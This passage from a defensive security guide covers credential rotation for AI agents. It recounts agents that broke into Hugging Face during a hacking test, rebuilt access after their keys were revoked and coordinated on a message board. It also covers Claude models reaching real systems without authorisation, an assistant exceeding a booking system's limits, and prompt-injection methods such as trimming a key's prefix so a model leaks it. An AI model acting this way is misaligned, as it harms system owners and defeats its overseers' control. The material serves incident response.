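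If the agent's record does contain the 40 downloads, the developer has to find out what prompted them. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracing who gave the agent its authority separately from where the text that influenced it came from. A misled agent, which security researchers call a confused deputy, passes every check on its authority because its token is valid and its user did delegate the work. Only the origin of the text reveals the problem, so the developer should look at what the agent read just before its behaviour changed.

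A developer may suspect that a particular text, such as an issue, caused the behaviour. To test this, the developer gives the agent a worthless token in a sealed environment and reruns the task with and without the issue. A single rerun proves little, because the same input can produce different behaviour. But if the agent tries to download everything in eight of ten runs with the issue and in none of ten without it, the issue almost certainly caused the behaviour.

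Agents also overstep when nobody has misled them. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discusses an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. ASD recommends restricting what agents can access and having a person approve their actions. It mentions no stolen credential and doesn't advise rotation, which fits the cause, since the assistant would presumably have done the same with a new password.

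### Suspending the agent before replacing its key

If a malicious issue misled the agent, a new token won't help while the agent can still read that issue. Deleting the issue may not be enough, because the agent could have copied the instruction into its saved memory.

Emergency rotation normally treats revoking and replacing as one job, but here the developer should separate them. If the agent may have disclosed its token, the developer should revoke it at once, but the agent shouldn't get a replacement until someone has found and removed the cause:

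1. Stop the agent and every sub-agent it started.
2. Save the transcript, memory and configuration before anyone cleans them up.
3. Find the text that misled the agent and remove it from every place the agent reads.
4. Restore the agent's memory from before the incident, or clear it. Check any shared files it wrote as well, because other agents may read them.
5. Remove permissions that the task doesn't need. With a token for one repository, the agent couldn't download the other 39 even if something misled it again.
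6. Issue the new credential and watch the first run.

The same order works for an agent that overstepped without being prompted to, except that step 3 then concerns the task itself. The developer may have set a goal that the agent couldn't reach by permitted means.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents running OpenAI's models broke into its systems to find the answers to a test of hacking ability, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21. OpenAI's later technical report gives the sequence:

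| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert reports suspicious network activity. Responders trace it to the test and advise that the test can continue. |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have administrator access to the server that supplies their software packages. OpenAI takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
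| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and collect credentials there. |
| July 13 | Agents steal the key that the rebuilt package server uses to sign tokens. |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual requests concerning identities and permissions. |
| July 19, 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud. |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test. |

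The revocation on July 5 did little lasting good. OpenAI had also removed the shared package credential from new runs, so the agents restarted with less access. They still reached the internet within about a day, and by July 9 they had obtained new access tokens valid for a year. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which summarises a talk by OpenAI, adds that the company had deleted the messages agents were leaving for one another. The agents set up a new message board on July 8.

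The causes lay mostly in the tasks and the models, which new credentials couldn't change. OpenAI blames tasks that may have been impossible, models that worked persistently for long periods, and the agents' messages to one another. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In experiments OpenAI ran afterwards, giving the models the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This suggests that changing an agent's instructions can matter far more than replacing its credentials.

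Material that agents leave behind can also mislead or equip other agents. On July 19, six days after the theft, agents running a different model found the stolen signing key in the package server's storage. The key still worked, and they used it to create a new administrator token for themselves.

Responders misread the June 27 alert, a mistake that would be easy to repeat. They correctly matched the activity to a test run, which ruled out an outside thief, but an identified agent can still do harm. The test continued for another week until the package server failed under the load.

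The delay on July 19 was shorter, but it still gave the agents time to read the 956 secrets. They did so 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and almost three more hours passed before responders began stopping the test. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for alerts from the system that monitors its models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, staff would have paused the agents by about 13:03, well before they read the secrets.

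### What happened to the credentials afterwards

Hugging Face and OpenAI dealt with the same agents but needed different first responses. To Hugging Face, the agents were outside intruders with stolen credentials. Hugging Face couldn't suspend them, so it had to cut off their access. It revoked and rotated the affected credentials, began a wider precautionary rotation and recommended that users rotate their access tokens.

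The wider rotation seems to have been the right decision. By July 16, Hugging Face had identified unauthorised access to "several credentials" used by its services. OpenAI later listed credentials for production databases, cloud accounts, the company VPN, code repositories and the staff messaging platform, along with dozens of API keys for other companies' services. If Hugging Face had rotated only the credentials it could already prove the agents had taken, it might have missed some of these.

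Finding out which credentials an intruder has touched is slow. Hugging Face used language models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then ran an open-weight model on its own servers, which also avoided sending the credentials in those logs to another firm.

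On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials its responders had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already rotated two of them, which helped both companies realise they were investigating the same intrusion.

OpenAI has disclosed less about its own credentials. It deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. According to Willison, OpenAI also started revoking affected credentials on July 19. But neither OpenAI's July statement nor its technical report mentions rotating the 956 secrets, which included credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI may well have replaced them without reporting it. The secrets were exposed once agents had read them, so any that still worked needed replacing.

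The agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. An agent's operator can't rotate another company's credentials, so the most it can do is tell the owner quickly. OpenAI has promised to notify the affected services but hasn't disclosed whether anyone replaced the credentials.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic responded to its own incidents mostly with suspensions. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth incident. In all four, the test's instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

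The misleading text came from the people running the test, so a model with fresh credentials would have received the same false instructions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones, while it added safeguards.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious behaviour. In various cases, Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around limits on its web access, or reached data that a site had put behind a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal and notified the government agencies whose websites were involved. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live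 web access for internal evaluations.

In the cases involving a site's token, the site's owner should replace it if Claude obtained it, because a copy may now be in Anthropic's transcripts. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them replaced a token.

### A rule for deciding under uncertainty

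Owners often have to act before they know the cause. Let p be the probability that the credential is really exposed, C the cost of a needless rotation and L the loss that rotation would avert if the credential is exposed. Rotation costs C and saves L with probability p, so it is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or:

p > C/L

(This counts C as a cost even when the leak is real. If the owner would have to replace a leaked credential eventually anyway, only false alarms waste C, and the threshold falls slightly to C/(C + L).)

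Estimating p is harder than it looks, because compromised runs are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 20,000 runs a day, of which two are compromised. Its detector catches 90% of compromised runs and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of normal ones. In an average day there are:

- 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 correct alarms
- 19,998 × 0.005 = about 100 false alarms

Only 1.8 of about 102 alarms are correct, so the chance that any one alarm is right is about 1.8%. Whether the company should rotate at every alarm depends on what a rotation costs. If each correct alarm lets it avert a $50,000 loss:

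| Cost of one rotation | Threshold (C/L) | Cost of rotating at every alarm, per day | Loss averted per day | Decision at 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.4% | $20,400 | $90,000 | Rotate |
| $5,000, because of an outage | 10% | $509,000 | $90,000 | Don't rotate on the alarm alone |

The break-even cost is about $880 per rotation.

Reducing false alarms raises p much more than catching more compromised runs does. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% increases p to only 1.9%, while halving the false-alarm rate increases it to 3.5%. To reach the 10% threshold with 90% detection, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%.

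The example assumes that every compromised run exposes a credential. Many won't, since a misled agent can do damage with its own token without revealing it. If only one compromised run in five leaks the credential, p falls to 0.35%, and even the $200 rotation isn't quite worthwhile. Even a brief look for the cause is therefore useful, because p is far higher when the alarm is about a request with no matching agent run than when it is about an agent that made too many downloads.

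L includes only the loss that rotation can still prevent, which may be very little once a thief has copied the data. If the agent is still misled and receives the new key, L is close to zero, so rotation isn't worthwhile however high the probability is.

### What automation and suspension change

Automation lowers C. If software can replace a key for $20, the threshold in the example falls to 0.04%, and rotation is worthwhile even when an alarm is very doubtful. But most of the $5,000 in the costly case comes from the outage, so automation helps only if the agent can switch keys without stopping. Giving each agent its own key also lowers C, because the outage then affects only one agent.

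With about 100 false alarms a day, automatic rotation will revoke some agents' keys in the middle of long tasks, and their failed requests may set off further alarms. An attacker who can plant text that triggers the detector could also keep an agent offline indefinitely. Capping automatic rotations per agent, and having a person review any agent that reaches the cap, would contain both problems.

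Suspension is usually cheaper than rotation and gives staff time to improve their estimate of p. If pausing one run costs $10 and would avert the same loss, the threshold for pausing is 0.02%, so the company can pause at every alarm. If a 15-minute review then confirms 90% of the correct alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about 1.6 correct alarms and 5 false ones remain each day. This raises p from 1.8% to about 24%, which is high enough to justify even the $5,000 rotation.

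The reviews take about 25 hours a day, more than three people's full-time work. A second AI model could do much of this work, but its mistakes may not be independent of the detector's, in which case p would rise less.

If the evidence points to an outsider, the owner should block the agent's token at the service before investigating, because pausing the agent doesn't stop a thief who has a copy of the token. If many agents share that token, blocking it causes the same outage, and the $5,000 threshold applies again.

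### How reliable are the detectors?

The rule requires the detector's error rates, which are hard to find for real agents. Hugging Face credits its detection of the intrusion to language models that sort security signals, but doesn't say how many false alarms they produced. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

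OpenAI reports that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, a separate model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Both results concern an incident that OpenAI had already studied in detail. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for either system, so the results don't show how well either one distinguishes dangerous behaviour from harmless behaviour.

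Serious cases can be rare. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its own records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that were flagged. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

That is about one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts. If each flag had triggered a $200 rotation, the total would have been $1.84 billion. This isn't a fault in the first scan, which Anthropic designed to be broad and never meant to trigger anything by itself. But a first filter this sensitive would be useless as a trigger for rotation without a second check.

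The search found all four known incidents, but a detector that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these ones looked like. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident because it left out some transcripts from runs with internet access. That incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic identified it only after finding the missing transcripts in August. By then, a credential stolen in January could have been in use for seven months.

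None of this evidence measures how often an anomaly means a credential has leaked. It gives reasonable support for pausing a single run automatically, since a mistaken pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. It also supports automatic rotation for keys that software can replace without an outage. An anomaly alone is too weak a reason to rotate a key that many agents share or a production system uses. The FBI's advice to revoke automatically, with staff reviewing afterwards, concerns credentials already known to be compromised.

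### Triggers and graded responses

OpenAI is developing a list of triggers for escalating an incident, with a response for each level of severity. Its examples are attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of another organisation's security controls. These concern the behaviour of models, and OpenAI hasn't published which of them would lead it to revoke a credential. The reasons for revocation that Surapani and colleagues give, such as a finished task or a removed tool, mostly concern routine changes. An owner needs both kinds of trigger, together with a decision about the agent and a separate one about its credential:

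| What the owner knows | Agent | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded change explains the anomaly | Keep it running | Leave it in place |
| The agent did something unusual and the cause is unclear | Pause the run | Stop renewing its tokens |
| The agent followed outside text or exceeded its task, with no sign of a leak | Suspend it and examine its inputs, memory and permissions | Reduce its permissions, and replace it if that is cheap |
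| The agent may have disclosed the credential | Suspend and examine it | Revoke now, replace when the agent returns |
| Requests match no agent run | Stop it until its machine is known to be clean | Revoke now and rotate whatever else the thief could reach |
| Someone has read a store of secrets or a signing key | Suspend every agent that depends on it | Rotate the signing key and everything in the store |

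If an agent gets past another organisation's controls, as in OpenAI's third example, that organisation also needs a prompt warning because it may have to replace its own credentials.

Someone must have the authority to take these steps at any hour. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if alerted staff don't respond. Short-lived tokens make it easy to set a similar default for other agents. After an alarm, the broker that issues an agent's tokens can refuse to renew them until a person approves. If nobody responds, the agent's access ends within minutes or an hour, and restoring it after a false alarm takes one approval.

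## When does a disclosed vulnerability call for rotation as well as a patch?

A disclosed vulnerability calls for rotation when an attacker could have used it to copy a credential before the patch arrived, and the owner has no good evidence that nobody did. A patch repairs the flawed software but has no effect on a credential someone has already copied, because the service that accepts the credential is usually a separate system.

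Suppose a malicious repository can make the example agent send its API key to a stranger. An attacker steals the key this way on November 15, and the agent's software automatically installs a patch on December 28. The patch prevents further thefts by this route, but the attacker can keep using the stolen key until someone disables it.

The patch should normally come first, since a new key in vulnerable software can leak just as the old one did. If attackers are already using the old key, the owner should revoke it immediately and issue the replacement after patching.

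### Five questions to ask in order

1. Could the flaw reveal credentials, or run code where they are readable? If it only lets an attacker crash the agent, a patch is enough.
2. Could an attacker reach the vulnerable version? If nobody ran that version, or if it never handled anything from outsiders, a patch is enough.
3. For how long? The period starts when the owner began using the vulnerable version, which may be years before the disclosure, and ends when the owner installed the patch. Any credential that the software could read during that time, and that still works, is a candidate for rotation.
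4. Has anyone exploited the flaw? If attackers were using it while the owner's system was within reach, the owner should rotate without waiting for proof of a theft.
5. Would the logs show an attack? If they would, and they are clean for the whole period, a patch is enough. If they wouldn't, the owner has to decide under uncertainty.

Answering the first two questions rules out the most work and takes no forensic skill. The owner only needs to know which versions ran where and whose input they processed.

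### What owners did after Heartbleed and Citrix Bleed

Owners often patch a vulnerability without rotating the credentials it may have exposed, as two disclosures from before AI agents were common show. Heartbleed, disclosed on April 7, 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts connections for much of the web. An attacker could send a short message labeled as much longer than it was, and the server would fill out its reply with up to 64 kilobytes from its own memory, which could include the private key behind the site's certificate. Vulnerable versions had been available for two years.

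Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, tracked popular websites that were still vulnerable two days after the disclosure. Within a month, their owners had done the following:

| Step | Share of vulnerable sites |
|---|---|
| Patched the software | 73% |
| Replaced the certificate | 10.1% |
| Replaced it and changed the private key | About 8.7% |
| Replaced it and revoked the old one | About 1.9% |

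Among sites that replaced their certificates, 14% kept the same private key, which defeats the purpose of replacing them, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. The last two rows are based on these findings.

These sites were probably worse than average, since the most careful owners had patched before the first scan. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, also examined 107,712 certificates on servers that had been vulnerable and were since patched. After three weeks, owners had replaced 26.7% of these certificates and revoked fewer than 13%. Only 4.1% of the replacements made because of Heartbleed reused the old key. In ordinary times, up to 53% of replacements reused it, partly because administrators resubmit the same certificate request.

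Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* found that 14% of affected sites had replaced the certificate, revoked the old one and changed the key. Another 5% had replaced the certificate but kept the same key. Netcraft considered these sites to be in the most dangerous position because their administrators probably believed they had finished.

Uncertainty may explain much of the inaction. A bug disclosed in 2008 had limited the OpenSSL keys generated on the Debian operating system to a few hundred thousand possibilities. Attackers could list them all, so every affected key was certainly weak. Durumeric and colleagues found that owners patched Heartbleed faster than the Debian bug but replaced certificates more slowly, and they suspect that possible key theft seemed less urgent. Zhang and colleagues argue that administrators should have assumed their keys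 were stolen, because OpenSSL kept no record of the messages that attackers used. They calculated that some unrevoked certificates would remain valid until 2020.

Attackers used the Citrix Bleed vulnerability (public identifier CVE-2023-4966) to steal session cookies instead of keys. A session cookie is a credential that a browser holds after someone has logged in. The flaw was in NetScaler, equipment that many companies use for remote logins. Attackers had been exploiting it since August 2023, and Citrix released a patch on October 10. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *LockBit 3.0 Ransomware Affiliates Exploit CVE-2023-4966 Citrix Bleed Vulnerability* reports that affiliates of the LockBit ransomware group needed no password if they had valid cookies.

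Sessions stolen through Citrix Bleed still worked after the patch. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found attackers still breaking into organisations that had patched. In *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023), Mandiant tells administrators to upgrade and then end every session. It also advises them to consider rotating the credentials of everyone with access through the equipment, because it had found no logs that record exploitation. Paganini (2023) reported in *Citrix provides additional measures to address Citrix Bleed* that, by late November, Citrix was also urging customers to end all sessions.

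### When missing evidence counts as exposure

A clean log is reassuring only if an attack would have left a mark in it. Let q be the owner's estimate, before looking, of the probability that someone exploited the flaw to take the credential. Let s be the chance that the logs would show such an attack. If a search finds nothing, the remaining probability is:

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

If q is 5% and logs that would catch 95% of attacks contain no sign of one, the probability falls to 0.26%. If the logs can't reveal the attack, it stays at 5%. The previous section's threshold for a rotation that costs $200 is 0.4%, so the owner should rotate only if the logs can't reveal the attack. For a $5,000 rotation the threshold is 10%, so the owner shouldn't rotate in either case without a further reason for suspicion.

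A credential should be treated as exposed, even without evidence of theft, if the flaw could reveal it, outsiders could reach the flaw, and no log could have recorded the theft. The same applies if the owner never kept the relevant logs or has deleted them. A known attack campaign strengthens the case by raising q.

Credentials shouldn't be treated as exposed when good records cover the whole vulnerable period and show no attack. Durumeric and colleagues had recordings of all the traffic at several networks, which would show a Heartbleed attack even though OpenSSL's own logs wouldn't. They found no attempts until 21 hours and 29 minutes after the disclosure. A server on one of those networks was probably safe during the recorded months if its owner patched it on the first day. But even the longest set of recordings covered only parts of the two years the flaw existed.

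A vendor's statement that it knows of no attacks is limited evidence that none have happened. When Citrix released its patch, it had no indication from customers or industry partners that an exploit existed. Mandiant later traced attacks back to late August, about six weeks before the patch.

### Two flaws in Claude Code

None of the following advisories and disclosures about agent software recommended rotation to users:

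| Flaw | What could leak | End of the vulnerable period | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code | Anything the developer's account could read | Version 1.0.111, September 2025 | Update |
| CVE-2026-21852, Claude Code | The Anthropic API key | Version 2.0.65, December 2025 | Update |
| File-reading flaw, Claude Code GitHub Action | The API key and possibly other secrets in the workflow | Version 2.1.128, May 2026 | Harden the workflow |
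| CVE-2026-32173, Azure SRE Agent | The agent's commands and their output, including any credentials | Microsoft's own fix, disclosed April 2026 | None needed |

Both Claude Code CVEs involve files that a repository can contain. Claude Code reads some of its settings from the project's folder so that colleagues on the same project can share them. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes how a stranger could abuse this through a repository. Donenfeld and Vanunu work for the security company Check Point, which reported the flaws to Anthropic.

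CVE-2026-21852 let a settings file change where Claude Code sends its requests. When a developer started the program in a malicious repository, it sent requests containing the full API key to the attacker's server before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Check Point reported the flaw on October 28, 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on December 28. An attacker could have stolen a key at any time in those two months, or earlier if the installed version already had the flaw.

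A thief could use the key to run up charges. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that it also gives access to files that colleagues have uploaded to the same workspace in Anthropic's console. Anthropic blocks direct downloads of uploaded files, but they got around this by asking Claude to copy a file and then downloading the copy.

CVE-2025-59536 allowed a repository's settings to make Claude Code run an attacker's command while the trust prompt was still on the screen. Because the command runs as the developer, the credentials that may need rotation on a typical laptop include the SSH key, the GitHub token and the cloud login. The command could also have installed persistent malware, and if it did, the developer has to clean the machine before putting new credentials on it. Check Point reported the flaw on September 3, 2025, and Anthropic fixed it 19 days later.

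For many developers, however, CVE-2025-59536 requires only a patch. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attack works only if someone starts Claude Code in an untrusted directory. A developer who used the vulnerable versions only on personal projects can stop at the second question. Company repositories need a little more care because, as Donenfeld and Vanunu warn, an attacker could have added the malicious settings through one colleague's compromised account.

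For both flaws, a developer can check the repository for evidence of an attack. Git keeps old versions of files, so the developer can search each project's history for a setting that redirects requests or starts an unfamiliar MCP server. The search is less conclusive if someone has rewritten the history. A developer who tried out dozens of strangers' repositories and deleted most of them can't search the deleted ones, and should replace the API key, which takes a few minutes. Replacing everything exposed by CVE-2025-59536 is a much larger job, so it makes sense to start with the credentials that would do the most damage if stolen.

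Severity scores don't help in deciding whether to rotate credentials as well as patch. The main effect of CVE-2026-21852 is theft of the key, yet NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (2026) gives it only 5.3 out of 10. The other flaw scores 8.7.

In its advisory for CVE-2026-21852, as GitLab reproduces it, Anthropic mentions a possible leak of API keys and tells users who update manually to install the latest version. Users with automatic updates "have received this fix already". That is true of the software, but those users may think they have nothing to do. By the time the CVE appeared on January 21, 2026, a key stolen on November 15 would have been usable for 67 days. Donenfeld and Vanunu also advise readers to update and to inspect settings files, but don't suggest replacing keys.

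### Claude Code in GitHub workflows

Anthropic also offers Claude Code as a GitHub Action, which runs the agent automatically when, for example, someone opens an issue. Microsoft found that the Action removed secrets from the environment of the commands Claude ran, but the file-reading tool had no such protection. That tool could open the file where Linux lists a running program's environment variables, which included the Anthropic API key.

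Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the theft in their own test repository. Their malicious text presented the task as a compliance review and told Claude to remove the first seven characters of the value it found. Those characters were the prefix "sk-ant-", which might have made Claude refuse to print the key and which GitHub's scanner uses to recognise and hide such keys. An attacker can recover the full key by adding the prefix back.

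Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5. Each repository's vulnerable period began when its owner set up such a workflow, possibly months earlier. Attackers could reach the flaw if the workflow processed text from strangers, as it does in many public repositories, but probably not in a private repository that only trusted colleagues can write to.

The fourth question has no clear answer. Microsoft began its research after seeing attempted prompt injections against several vendors' agents in public repositories, but it doesn't report a real theft through this flaw. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that, according to Anthropic, attackers exploited some variants of other flaws in the Action before disclosure. Tenable (2026) found another route, in which a pull request could contain settings that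 start a malicious MCP server. Once a user with the right permissions triggered the workflow, the server could run commands with access to all the workflow's secrets. Tenable recommends updating to the fixed version, 1.0.78.

Logs may help show whether an attacker exploited the vulnerability. In Microsoft's test, GitHub's record of the run showed Claude opening the special file. But owners who search old comments for "sk-ant-" would miss a key without its prefix, and an attacker can hide the instructions in a part of the issue that browsers don't display. The stolen key may also have gone straight to an outside website. Because the evidence is incomplete and a workflow's API key is easy to replace, the owner of a public repository that ran a vulnerable version on strangers' text should rotate the key.

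Microsoft's hardening advice doesn't include rotation, but it would make rotation easier. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow, so that replacing a key affects only one workflow. It also recommends monitoring each key's use at the provider, which would help owners answer the fifth question better. Finally, it recommends that no workflow combine untrusted input, access to secrets and the ability to communicate externally. Workflows that follow this rule would lack at least one thing that Microsoft's attack needed.

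### Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft agent that monitors and repairs customers' cloud systems. SecurityV0 (2026) describes how a free account and about 15 lines of Python let Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at Enclave AI, watch other customers' agents at work. The service that broadcast each session accepted a valid login from any organisation, without checking that it belonged to the customer who owned the session.

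An eavesdropper could see the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, and every command and its output. In Tsarimi's test environment, the output included credentials for deploying live web applications. The vulnerable period began with the product's public preview, before its general release on March 10, 2026, and lasted until Microsoft fixed its servers. A customer who doesn't know the date of the fix can safely use April 2, when Microsoft disclosed the flaw, as the end of the period.

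STAR Labs' *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) gives Microsoft's exploitation status for the flaw as "Not Exploited". Citrix Bleed is a good reason to ask how Microsoft would know. Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) describes the eavesdropping as silent, so victims would have had no sign of it. SecurityV0 points out that only a log of which organisation connected to which session could show whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Microsoft ran the service, so it would hold any such log.

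SecurityV0 reports that customers needed no action. That is true of the patch, but Microsoft's fix couldn't invalidate a database password that the agent had displayed in March. Customers can't find out who was watching, but they may have records of what the agent did. SecurityV0 suggests using such records to find the commands that returned sensitive output and identify the credentials that may need rotation. If the agent never displayed a secret, this flaw gives the customer no reason to rotate anything. Customers without records should replace every credential the agent could have displayed, starting with the most powerful.

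### Can anyone afford to rotate after disclosures?

The main objection to replacing every credential after every advisory is cost. An agent depends on hundreds of software packages, and their developers constantly publish new advisories. If a company receives 300 relevant advisories a year and has 50 credentials that cost $200 each to replace, replacing them all every time would cost $3 million a year. Staff would also spend so much time on it that they would probably make mistakes with the rotations that matter.

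A company needs to rotate credentials only for flaws that could reveal them and were within an attacker's reach. Suppose 30 of a company's 300 flaws could reveal credentials, ten of those were within an attacker's reach, and each of the ten involved five credentials. The company would make 50 rotations for $10,000. These figures are invented, and the real proportions will vary with the software.

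OpenSSL's history gives some idea of how rare such flaws are in mature software. Durumeric and colleagues counted six flaws documented by the project over 13 years that let attackers run code and compromise private data on servers, and two others that exposed private keys, or about one flaw every 20 months. Four more let attackers read encrypted traffic, which could expose an API key because the agent sends it with every request. Agent software is much younger, and its record is worse so far. Between July 2025 and May 2026, Claude Code and its GitHub Action had at least five flaws that could expose credentials. Even so, the second question would have ruled out rotation for most individual users for some of these flaws.

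After Heartbleed, the cost of revoking certificates was an obstacle. Browsers check for revoked certificates partly by downloading lists, and one issuer's list grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many other companies, estimated that distributing the revocations would cost about $400,000 a month. Its *The Heartbleed Aftermath* reports that the company still replaced and revoked every certificate it managed. API keys don't have this problem, because the service that issued a key can reject it without notifying anyone else. The remaining work is finding the copies and avoiding an outage.

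Short-lived tokens reduce the work further, because expired tokens don't need replacing. CVE-2026-21852 was published 24 days after Anthropic fixed the flaw. If another flaw followed the same timetable, any one-hour token it leaked would have expired long before the token's owner read about the flaw. The owner would only need to replace longer-lived root credentials, if the flaw exposed them. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommended after Heartbleed that issuers shorten the life of certificates, since so few owners revoke them.

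Regular rotation limits the use of a stolen key only if the old credential stops working soon after it is replaced. Google was already replacing its main website's certificate about every two weeks before Heartbleed, but each certificate was typically valid for more than three months. Someone who stole the key to a replaced certificate could have kept using it until the certificate expired or Google revoked it.

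## What must be rotated when a third-party component proves malicious?

Once a malicious component has run, every credential it could read counts as exposed, even if nobody gave it that credential. An editor extension may need no key, for example, but it runs under the developer's account and can open the same files. The makers of a malicious package built it to collect credentials, so there is usually no doubt that an attack took place, as there can be after a vulnerability disclosure.

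Logs seldom narrow down which credentials must be rotated. In March 2026, malware in two releases of LiteLLM, the AI gateway described earlier, encrypted the data it collected before sending it out, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). A network log could show that data had left the machine, but not which keys were in it. The advisory in GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) therefore tells anyone who installed and ran the software to assume that any credentials available to its environment may have leaked.

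The credentials available to a malicious component include those it can get from other programs, as well as those stored in files. Hsu (2026), in *Postmortem*, describes a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension from the makers of the build tool Nx. Hsu tells its users to replace every credential on the disk and every one that their command-line tools could have issued at the time. Malware can get temporary credentials through a cloud provider's own program if the developer is logged in, and it can retrieve the contents of a password manager that is unlocked.

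The rule applies only if the component ran, but a component can run without anyone opening it. Many packages run a script during installation, and LiteLLM 1.82.8 included a type of file that Python executes whenever Python starts. If the component ran in a container that held one token and had no access to the rest of the machine, only that token needs replacing.

### What different components can read

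| | Malicious program on the laptop | Malicious remote MCP server | Honest supplier that lost its customers' tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials to replace first | Everything the developer's account can read or obtain | The tokens sent to the server, and any secrets in the agent's requests | Every token the supplier held for the customer |
| State of the laptop | Compromised | Probably clean | Unaffected |
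| Who can revoke | The developer, at each service | The developer, at each service | The supplier or the platform for all customers, and each customer for its own grant |

A malicious package, a skill containing code and an MCP server installed on the laptop all belong in the first column. A skill that consists only of written instructions can reach what the agent can reach, which may be less than the developer's whole account if the agent runs in a sandbox. But if the developer follows the instructions and installs something outside the sandbox, the whole account is exposed.

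A remote MCP server runs on someone else's machine and can't open the laptop's files. It receives the token issued for it and whatever the agent sends in its requests. If the developer has also pasted a GitHub token into the server's settings, that token needs to be rotated too. The server's replies enter the agent's context, so a prompt injection in a reply could make the agent read a file of keys and send it in the next request. A record of the agent's tool calls would show this. Without one, it is safer to treat everything the agent could read as exposed.

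When attackers steal tokens from an honest supplier, no malicious code has run on the customer's machines, so those machines don't need cleaning. The customer does need a list of every grant it ever gave the supplier, including grants for features it no longer uses.

### Tracing each credential to the next

The list of secrets to rotate starts with every credential the malicious component could read. Each credential may give access to more secrets, so the owner searches everything that credential can access and adds any secrets found to the list. The owner then does the same for each added secret until the search finds no new ones.

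Suppose a malicious package ran on the example developer's laptop and could read the agent's four credentials. The details below are invented, but each kind of finding is common.

| Pass | Exposed credential | What it opens | New secrets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model API key | The provider's models and uploaded files | None |
| 1 | GitHub token | 40 private repositories | A deployment key and a chat bot's token |
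| 1 | Cloud login | The test server and its store of secrets | The test database's password and a payment provider's key |
| 1 | Email refresh token | The mailbox, including password-reset links | The password to a package registry account, which the thief can reset |
| 2 | Deployment key | The production server | The production database's password and a key for signing tokens |
| 2 | Chat bot's token | Staff channels | A monitoring key that a colleague once pasted |
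| 2 | Test database password, payment key, registry account | Their own services | None |
| 3 | Production database password, signing key, monitoring key | Their own services | None |

The list has grown from 4 credentials to 12. Two of the new ones come from production, although the agent was only supposed to deploy to a test server.

If a malicious remote MCP server received only its own token, the list of credentials to replace might contain just that one. If the developer had instead connected GitHub and the mailbox to a supplier that lost both tokens, the list would start with those two and grow to eight. The developer's laptop would be clean, but they would still have to replace two-thirds of the credentials that the victim of the malicious package does.

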